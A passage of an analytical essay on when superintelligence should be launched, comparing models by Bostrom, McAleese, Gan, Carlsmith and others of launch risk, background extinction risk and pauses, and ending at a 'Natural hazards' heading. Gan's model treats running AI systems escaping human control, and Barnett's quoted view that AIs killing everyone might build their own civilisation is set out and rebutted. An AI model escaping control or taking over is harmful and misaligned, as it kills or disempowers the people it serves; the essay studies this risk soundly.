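#### Where the result breaks down

The planner is an optimistic assumption. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries pursue dangerous technology because they fear falling behind their rivals or being conquered. He argued that this fear does not go away as countries get richer. A wealthy country might be willing to spend heavily on safety and still build a weapon because its enemy is building one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the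 benefit of growth, but think it would have to be severe and last a long time.

The result also requires every relevant technology to speed up together. Suppose that the hazard rate at time t is a danger term multiplied by a safety term, and that the safety term falls as (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup> because laws and protective tools improve at their own pace. If the danger term grows as the square root of 1 + t, the area under the hazard curve is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If a speed-up makes the danger term grow as (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup> and the safety term is unchanged, the area is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero. This example is adapted from one in the paper, with numbers added. A race to build more capable AI looks more like this example than the balanced progress in the main result, unless alignment research and the relevant laws speed up equally.

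The main result also concerns state risk, the danger of being at a certain level of technology, whereas launching superintelligence is a transition risk, the danger of moving from one level to another. The effect of faster progress on transition risk is ambiguous. The economist Charles Jones compares risky innovation to Russian roulette, in which each pull of the trigger carries the same risk whether the player pulls it today or next year. If new technologies are like that, faster progress brings the dangers sooner without changing their total. More generally, suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. The time needed to move between levels is inversely proportional to speed, so the total risk of the move is proportional to speed<sup>ζ−1</sup>. Doubling the speed doubles the total risk if ζ is 2, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and cuts it by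 about 29% if ζ is 0.5.

Safety policy can make moving faster the better choice, but only for some kinds of protection. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs about the same whether laboratories are running one dangerous experiment or ten, so it is cheaper to run the experiments at the same time. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because every laboratory needs its own.

If transition risk were the only danger, the safest path would be to stop advancing, since people would then never run the experiments ahead. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider a world where some risky technology already exists, and find that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's newsletter *Strategy* (2026), they add that the safest rate has an upper limit in some cases, but stays positive as long as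 there is any state risk.

It does not follow that people should build superintelligence. Technology as a whole can grow even if one especially dangerous branch of it does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner deny that their argument counts against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit they find in growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Applying the test to AI

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) was an early attempt to quantify the tradeoff for AI. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. For other dangers, McAleese used Toby Ord's estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century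 from nuclear war and from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. Together with natural hazards and other environmental damage, these risks come to about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

The case for hurrying depends on the dangers from other new technologies. Ord estimates the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 from other such dangers. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Like Bostrom in 2003, McAleese saw a case for building superintelligence before those dangers arrive. McAleese thought hurrying might reduce the total risk if the other transition risks were larger than the risk from AI, or were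 growing.

But Binder's condition depends on how much risk each year adds, and comparing the totals for a century can be misleading. If the 8% is spread evenly over a hundred years, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while alignment research removes one percentage point a year. On these assumptions, the risk is 50% if we launch immediately and about 4.5% if we wait the full fifty years. Hurrying would make sense only if most of the other danger came in the next few years, or if safety research reduced the risk far less than McAleese guessed. McAleese also points out that people could slow down the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that waiting for superintelligence would add less risk.

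*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the same tradeoff on a scale of months, over a period in which AI systems go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The catastrophe it models is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not mean extinction. The danger of waiting comes mainly from the AI systems already in use, which could escape control at any time, so the model compares two kinds of AI risk. A month's pause reduces total risk if the knowledge gained, multiplied by the hazard still to come, exceeds the hazard of running the existing systems for another month.

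Gan's main scenario takes its figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's pause is very valuable at the start, when systems are fairly harmless and nearly all the danger lies ahead. With safety research at its usual level, a pause does more harm than good from about month 16, because the systems in use are dangerous by then and little future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

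Gan also works out what happens if safety research teaches nothing. In that case, limiting the computing power for research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous system. But a complete one-year pause at the very beginning lowers it by 4.7 points, because the supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer then moves faster through the most dangerous levels. The pause would not have this benefit if moving faster made each step more dangerous, which many people fear would happen when a pause ended.

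McAleese and Gan make very different assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk. McAleese assumes that launch risk falls from 50% by one percentage point in a year, which is a 2% reduction. In Gan's scenario, research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later hazard in a month and about 64% in a year. Neither figure comes from measurement. Gan chose the second to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project that stricter regulation would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and says that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. The best time to launch depends so heavily on this number that people who agree about everything else can still recommend dates decades apart.

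#### A calculator whose structure decides the answer

The assumptions built into a model's structure can matter more than the numbers put into it, yet attract less attention. One example is the *AI Doom Calculator*, a 2026 web page from the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with existential risks. It compares a pause in AI development with open development. With the default settings, which the language model Grok 4.2 chose, the chance of doom is 99.87% with a pause and 17.60% without one.

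The calculator assumes that a pause drives AI development into 12 secret laboratories, each with a 38% chance of building a disastrous AI. The laboratories share nothing with one another, and a single failure dooms everyone, so all 12 must succeed. The chance of that is 0.62^12, or about 0.3%. In the open scenario, there are 24 open laboratories and 6 secret ones, each with an 8% chance of failure. An open laboratory that succeeds tells the world how to do it, and the calculator counts one open success as enough for everyone to win. The risk from AI in this scenario comes out at 9.7%.

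Most of the gap comes from these rules about who has to succeed. If all 30 laboratories in the open scenario had to succeed, as all the secret laboratories must under a pause, the risk from AI there would be about 92% instead of 9.7%. If the secret laboratories were as careful as the open ones, with an 8% chance of failure each, the pause would still carry a 63% risk from AI. The calculator contains no justification for treating an open laboratory's disaster as survivable and a secret laboratory's as fatal. Sharing a successful method helps only if the success comes before another laboratory's fatal mistake.

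Users can change the number of laboratories, but the page warns that fewer than ten under a pause is "very unrealistic". If that judgement about how well governments could enforce a ban is wrong, the comparison changes a great deal, although the other default settings still count heavily against a pause. They include a 24% chance of doom from engineered viruses and a 31% chance from nuclear war, 12 points of which the Lifeboat Foundation attributes to airstrikes on data centres that break the ban. Even if a pause meant that nobody ever built a dangerous AI, these settings would give a 59% chance of doom from other causes, most of it within about two decades. Ord's estimates for the comparable dangers, which McAleese used, total less than 10% for the whole century.

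## The view that the deaths of people now alive justify the gamble

The models described so far count deaths only as part of a catastrophe for the whole species. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts ordinary deaths too. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. An aligned superintelligence might bring that improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

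Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease may die during the operation, but without it a small daily risk of death adds up, and the patient can expect to live only several more months. A successful operation would bring many more years in better health.

The argument is based on a *person-affecting view*, in which the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom applies it to people alive today and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

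### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant yearly risk, the average remaining life is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years.

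If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

The general formula also allows for life getting better. Let m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> the quality of life before and after. Never launching gives q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub> quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − x) × q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>. Launching is better when

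x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises from 97% to 98.6% in the first case and from 33% to 67% in the second.

In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". Above that level of risk, launching no longer raises life expectancy, under assumptions that leave out a great deal. One assumption is that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. The average remaining life would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be roughly 0.001%.

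### How long to wait

A heart patient can also postpone surgery in the hope of a better surgeon. Suppose the launch risk starts at p<sub>0</sub> and safety research reduces it at a constant rate r. If the launch comes at time t, the expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when the launch risk has fallen to

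p* = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r)

With a death rate of 2.5% a year and research that removes 10% of the risk each year, p* is about 19%. The best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a discount of 3% a year, which makes a year of life a century from now count for only about 5% as much as a year now and cuts the 97% threshold to about 44%. The second is that life after a successful launch might be twice as good, which raises the threshold to about 72%. The third is that extra years may be worth less to people who already have many. Bostrom uses a typical value from health economics, by which doubling a person's remaining years makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining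 life and dying immediately, as most people would, but would accept a flip between tripling it and dying immediately.

The table shows the best wait when the launch risk starts at 50%. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Basic model | With 3% discount | Life twice as good | Extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
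| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

The complications matter most when safety research is slow, because when it is fast, the best wait is a few years whatever people think about discounting. With a 3% discount rate and research that removes 10% of the risk each year, launching immediately is a mistake if the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because waiting makes people more likely to live to enjoy it.

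A less obvious assumption, a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, does more to shorten the waits. At that rate, 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year. The actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8%, because most people are young and will die decades from now. Using 0.8% in the basic formula lowers the acceptable launch risk from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, this change lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years.

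The best launch date also varies from person to person. In the basic model, with research removing 10% of the risk a year, the best time to launch for someone with ten years left is when the risk has fallen to 48%, while for someone with 70 years left it is when the risk has fallen to 11%. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch. The idea that people have had a full life by about seventy would favor a later one, but Bostrom rejects it and suspects that extra years seem less valuable after seventy only because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

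### Moving fast, then pausing

These models assume that safety research progresses steadily. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once a superintelligence existed, because researchers could then test the real system under tight constraints and use its abilities in their own work. Progress would soon slow as the easiest problems were solved. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

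Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the launch risk is now 50%, and research removes 5% of that risk each year until the system is ready. The risk will then be about 39%, and the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the period of rapid progress and lowers the risk to about 20%. If developers could also choose how quickly to build the system, they would do best to skip the five years, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. In the model, the extra six points of risk are worth taking because some people would die during those five years and the discount would shrink the benefit for everyone else.

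Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has measured. It also assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished superintelligence before then. In Gan's model, by contrast, most of the danger of waiting comes from systems that are already running.

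Safety tests could change the launch date. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system's chance of failing a test equals its true risk. In the five-year scenario, if nobody knows the risk at the start, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because a system that keeps passing can launch earlier.

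Progress in medicine would be another reason to wait. If the annual death rate fell to one in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause in the five-year scenario would be 6.3 years. A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, even though it would change the results so much. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

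#### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help more. It might move the work to military projects or less careful countries. Computing hardware might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A temporary measure might also become a permanent ban.

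Bostrom thinks a pause carries the fewest of these dangers when a leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, since the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would carry more risk of militarisation and of continuing after it stopped being useful. An international ban would leave fewer places to evade it, but might require a worrying amount of surveillance and control.

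One commenter objected that many items on the list describe pauses that fail, and so are not arguments against a pause that works. The objection is fair, but anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Decker and Barnett

Nicholas Decker makes the argument more bluntly in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Decker calls extinction "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen" and concludes that people should develop advanced AI even at a substantial risk of extinction, if the only alternative is to stop entirely.

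But every killing brings forward a death that would have happened anyway, and nobody thinks this excuses murder. Bostrom's version of the argument is more careful because it counts the years of life people would lose. A reader of Decker's essay similarly argued that if only people now alive matter, bringing their deaths forward matters a great deal.

Decker also argues for leaving out future generations. People who would be born in a world without advanced AI would refuse the gamble, since they would have nothing to gain from it. But the slightest change in when their parents conceived would have produced different people, so there is no fixed group of future people whose interests we could consult. Even if this shows that extinction wrongs no particular future person, a world with nobody in it could still be worse than one full of people living good lives.

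Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also defends faster development by its benefits to people now alive, such as better medicine and greater prosperity. Barnett further argues that an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would prevent any later civilisation, whereas AIs that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own. Barnett concludes that the harm from an AI catastrophe would be confined to the eight billion people alive at the time, and that we should weigh it against the billions of lives AI could save or improve.

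This argument does not depend on the person-affecting view, but it works only if the AIs' civilisation is about as valuable as the human one it replaced. Nobody knows whether the AIs would be conscious, or whether they would care about anything worthwhile. If they filled space with paperclip factories, the loss would be as great as if an asteroid had wiped out humanity.

### Why universal death is not extinction

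"Everyone dies" can mean that each person now alive eventually dies, or that humanity goes extinct. If nobody builds superintelligence, the people now alive will die, but others will be born and there may still be billions of people in two hundred years, whereas there will be none if a superintelligence kills everyone. Ordinary mortality is therefore no evidence for the premise that every option carries a risk of extinction. That premise depends on dangers such as war and pandemics.

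Because m<sub>1</sub> is so small, Bostrom's rule for when to launch is almost the same as Binder's, but uses the death rate of individuals instead of the extinction rate of the species. If safety research removes about 10% of the risk each year, an extinction rate of 0.1% a year justifies a launch risk of about 1%. A death rate of 2.5% a year justifies about 19%, but someone who wants humanity to survive cannot use that figure.

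The surgery analogy has the same problem. Each person is like a patient who will die without treatment, but humanity as a whole might survive without it. Only someone who takes the person-affecting view can treat humanity like the patient, because on that view extinction is bad only for the people it kills.

#### Future generations

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the launch risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter concluded that, in the basic model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it guarantees survivors who could have children.

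Bostrom answered that the later models include factors missing from the first one, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, and the second deal's are very unequal. The commenter replied that high risks are also acceptable under the later models. In the basic timing model, for example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%.

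Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. If any of them had been able to do so, the people whose lives Bostrom wants to save would probably never have been born.

Even a modest concern for future people changes the results considerably. One commenter reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. People could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

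Bostrom had planned to include an analysis that counted future generations, but left it for later work that "might never get done". That analysis could give a different answer, since his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. On the forum, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies.

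#### The wish that humanity continue

Some critics argue that even a theory concerned only with living people should count their hopes for what happens after they die. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), says that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis leaves that concern out. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to a thousand.

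Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. Concern for family does not cover the wish for people to still exist in five hundred years, which only extinction would frustrate. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes but says they belong in the analysis he set aside.

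The forum discussion did not settle how strong these wishes are. One side pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. The other side pointed to nuclear waste policies made with the coming centuries in mind. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, and notes that they leave large debts to later generations. But people could care much less about future generations than about themselves and still think it terrible for humanity to end, and the 11-year wait in the commenter's calculation requires only that weaker concern.

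#### Consent

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He asks for a democratic decision backed by a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers may draw from the paper. He worries that people running AI companies will use the paper to justify going faster.

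When a forum critic raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a heart patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform a decision no matter who ought to make it. He also expects that the decision about superintelligence will be made through processes that are not morally ideal or fully legitimate. But nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation that other patients accept.

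## The view that waiting is the less risky choice

Many people who want to delay superintelligence accept the net-risk test. They favour delay because they think AI is by far the largest risk and the other risks build up slowly.

Most people who hold this view still want superintelligence eventually. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online companion to his book with Soares, Yudkowsky writes that both of them would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They deny that people must either take the risk now or lose the benefits forever.

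The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends delay more hesitantly in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay. He grants that every year of delay exposes humanity to other catastrophes, but still thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would hold back superintelligence for at least several years. He writes that if survival requires slowing down, opposing any slowdown amounts to saying "our plan is to die".

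### Estimates of the risk from AI

The case for waiting depends on how dangerous launching superintelligence would be, and estimates vary widely. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were almost certain that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put it above 10% within a decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

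Others are much less worried. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the company Mechanize, sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years, but gives no probability. In a 2016 survey that McAleese cites, the median expert gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, a wider category than extinction. The survey was done long before today's systems existed.

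The models use the risk of death if someone launches a superintelligence, which none of these figures measures exactly. Most are overall forecasts, which include the possibility that nobody launches one in the period. If the chance of death by AI within a decade is 10%, and the chance of a launch in that decade is 50%, the launch itself carries a risk of 20% (assuming AI is deadly only if someone launches a superintelligence). Forecasts also depend on how much safety work the forecaster expects. McAleese notes that Ord's 10% for this century assumes a serious effort to make AI safe.

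No one measured these numbers. Irving doesn't claim that the 50% is precise, and says it reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. The sensible way to use such numbers is to try several and see whether the advice changes.

### How long a wait can pay for itself

Suppose the launch risk is R<sub>0</sub> today and would be R<sub>1</sub> after a wait of T years, while the background risk is δ a year. As in Binder's model, assume that a successful launch ends all other dangers. If people launch now, humanity survives with probability 1 − R<sub>0</sub>. If they wait, humanity has to get through the wait and then the launch, so the probability is e<sup>−δT</sup>(1 − R<sub>1</sub>). Waiting is safer if

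e<sup>−δT</sup>(1 − R<sub>1</sub>) > 1 − R<sub>0</sub>

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the break-even delay:

T < ln((1 − R<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − R<sub>0</sub>))/δ

When the launch risks before and after waiting are both small, the longest worthwhile wait is roughly the reduction in launch risk divided by the yearly background risk. Cutting the launch risk from 10% to 5% is worth a wait of up to about 54 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, and up to about 5 years if it is 1%.

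The table shows the longest wait worth accepting in order to halve the launch risk.

| Launch risk today | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,350 years | 235 years |
| 50% | 405 years | 41 years |
| 33% | 223 years | 22 years |
| 10% | 54 years | 5.4 years |
| 5% | 26 years | 2.6 years |
| 1% | 5 years | 6 months |

Anyone who shares Irving's estimate can therefore ignore most of the argument about background risk, because even at 1% a year, halving the launch risk would justify waiting four decades. The background rate matters much more to people who put the launch risk at 5% or 10%, since 0.1% a year leaves plenty of time for research while 1% leaves very little.

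These are limits, not recommendations, because whether waiting makes sense also depends on how long the halving takes. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the halving takes about seven years, which is well within the 54-year limit but longer than the 5.4-year one. If research removes only 1% a year, the halving takes 69 years, which exceeds both limits, so waiting for all of it would be a mistake in either case.

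Even research that made the launch perfectly safe would not justify waiting for ever. Setting R<sub>1</sub> to zero gives the longest wait that could lower the total risk, a limit that also follows from Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If launching now carries a 50% risk and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the limit is 693 years.

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning one year at a time. He assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and an individual death rate of 0.75% a year, well below Bostrom's 2.5%. Another year of delay is worthwhile on these figures if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to the deaths of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this reduction for some years, because the easiest problems come first, but perhaps not for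 decades.

#### When the background risk changes

The background risk may change during the wait. Carlsmith worries that AI systems short of superintelligence will help more people to make biological weapons, and that defences will not keep up. The formula can account for this because it depends on the total hazard that builds up during the wait. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every decade, the break-even delay for cutting launch risk from 10% to 5% falls from 54 years to about 22. AI tools that made pandemics easier to stop would lengthen the break-even delay.

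A pause is also more dangerous if someone can break it in secret. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone secretly launches a superintelligence, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone. This adds about one percentage point a year to the risk of waiting, and cuts the 54 years to about five. Carlsmith considers secret violations a serious problem, and cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

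On the other hand, the formula assumes that a successful launch makes humanity safe from everything else, which overstates the risk added by waiting. If superintelligence removed only half of the background risk, a year's delay would add half as much risk, and the 54 years would become 108. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the first years after a successful launch were still quite dangerous.

### Waiting until the risk is negligible

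*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes developing AI slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. This standard is extremely demanding, because Ord, whose figures McAleese uses, puts the existential risk from natural hazards alone at about one in 10,000 (0.01%) per century, ten times that threshold.

If the 0.001% is treated as a limit on the risk of a launch, and that risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, reaching the limit takes about 92 years. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would run a risk of about 8.8% while it waited, almost as high as the 10% risk of launching on the first day. On these figures, the total risk is lowest, at 3.3%, with a wait of 23 years.

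Hendrycks and colleagues' limit would be about right for a civilisation that had already dealt with nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Only natural hazards would remain, so waiting a few more decades would add almost no extinction risk. The limit also suits someone who applies the added-risk test.

Carlsmith warns against such standards. He says some advocates of a pause would keep it in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety, or would want a pause even if the risk from AI were 1% or less. He argues that the decision to continue a pause should depend on how much safer another year would make the launch and on what else could go wrong in that year.

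### Learning before an irreversible choice

Another argument for waiting, which doesn't depend on AI becoming safer, is that it keeps open the choice of whether to build superintelligence. A society that delays can still build it later, but extinction from a failed launch would be permanent. People may also learn in the meantime which choice is better. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

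For example, suppose a system's launch risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, and five years of testing would reveal which. The background risk is 0.1% a year, and people want to survive the next century.

- Launching now carries an average risk of 20%.
- Never launching carries a risk of 9.5%.
- Testing for five years, and launching only if the risk turns out to be 1%, carries an average risk of about 5.5%.

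The tests reduce risk only by letting people decide not to launch a system that turns out to be dangerous. They don't change the system itself, so they are no help to anyone who would launch whatever the result.

Waiting also carries an irreversible risk, since a pandemic could kill everyone during the delay. Waiting is attractive because such a pandemic is unlikely in any one year, and the calculation above already includes this risk.

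It is less clear that people would learn much during a pause. Irving expects the most basic disagreements about AI to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He concludes that people should pause now, without waiting for agreement, but if his prediction is right, a pause is also less likely to settle those disagreements. If the decisive evidence comes only from running a superintelligence, everyone might still hold the same views after five years of study.

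Critics of pauses argue that alignment research would stagnate if work on more capable systems stopped. The history of safety research gives this argument some support. Before 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI systems to experiment on, and mostly did theoretical work and small experiments. This is a good objection to freezing all AI work, but researchers now have powerful systems that they understand poorly and could study for years. For this reason, Carlsmith wants any pause to allow experiments on real systems, including research done largely by AI.

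### Whether a pause could become permanent

The argument from irreversibility fails if delay is also irreversible. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) thinks it probably would be. On this account, Moore's law (the long-run trend towards cheaper computing) and a huge increase in investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, and investors are easily scared off. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest decline, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk, and suspects that humanity will not get a better chance than this one.

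In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace finds it hard to take seriously the fear that AI development would stop for an extremely long time. Grace thinks this is unlikely because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. Grace compares people with this fear to a burning man who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again, and suspects that they trust their own generation to make decisions but assume later ones will be passive.

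Grace's reply is brief and cites no precedents, but wolajacy's own account supports part of it. If computing keeps getting cheaper, losing investment would delay a restart without ruling it out. Suppose spending on the largest AI projects fell to a hundredth of its present level, and the cost of computing halved every two and a half years. After about 17 years, the smaller budget would buy as much computing as today's budget does now. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the delay would add a risk of about 1.7%, which would be worth accepting to cut the launch risk from 10% to 5%. At 1% a year, the delay would add about 16%, and the pause would have been a mistake.

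A small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters less when the launch risk is high. Suppose a ten-year pause would halve the launch risk, the background risk is 0.1% a year, and a permanent halt would be as bad as extinction. The pause is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 4% when the launch risk starts at 10%, or below about 33% when it starts at 50%.

Treating a permanent halt as equal to extinction favors wolajacy's argument, because billions of people could still be alive after a halt, even if it counted as an existential catastrophe. If the only goal is to avoid extinction over the next century, a permanent halt at this background risk has a 9.5% chance of failure, slightly less than a launch with a 10% risk.

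Carlsmith also thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that anyone could enforce the decision. He expects even a determined international effort to hold for years, not many decades. Even a short pause could end badly if authoritarian governments caught up during it or if enforcing it put too much power in a few hands. These dangers are a reason to care how a pause ends. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), for instance, defends pauses in which one company stops training new models but resumes if its rivals don't stop too. The company would keep its staff working on alignment and products during the pause, rather than dismiss them and hope to rehire them.

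#### What evidence would decide it

Earlier interruptions to research are the most obvious evidence of how long a pause might last. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. Biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them within a few years. But human reproductive cloning has remained off-limits for decades. Demand for cloning was always much smaller than demand for AI, so a long halt to AI seems less likely if businesses still want better systems after the pause begins. A slump in demand during a pause would support wolajacy's view.

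Researchers could also find out how much of recent progress depends on investment. wolajacy argues that AI progress no longer looks exponential once one controls for spending. The estimate Carlsmith cites suggests that better algorithms also matter a great deal, and people can keep inventing those with less money. But finding many of them requires expensive experiments, so a fall in investment might slow algorithmic progress too. If laboratories with small budgets continued to make rapid progress during a funding slump, a permanent halt would look unlikely, and a leaky pause would look more dangerous.

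## How likely extinction is without advanced AI

The calculations so far use a background risk of 0.1% or 1% a year. Most published estimates of extinction risk from causes other than AI are below 0.1%, and those for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of several hundred.

*Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Evidence that a war could kill billions is therefore only weak evidence that it could cause extinction.

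### Natural hazards

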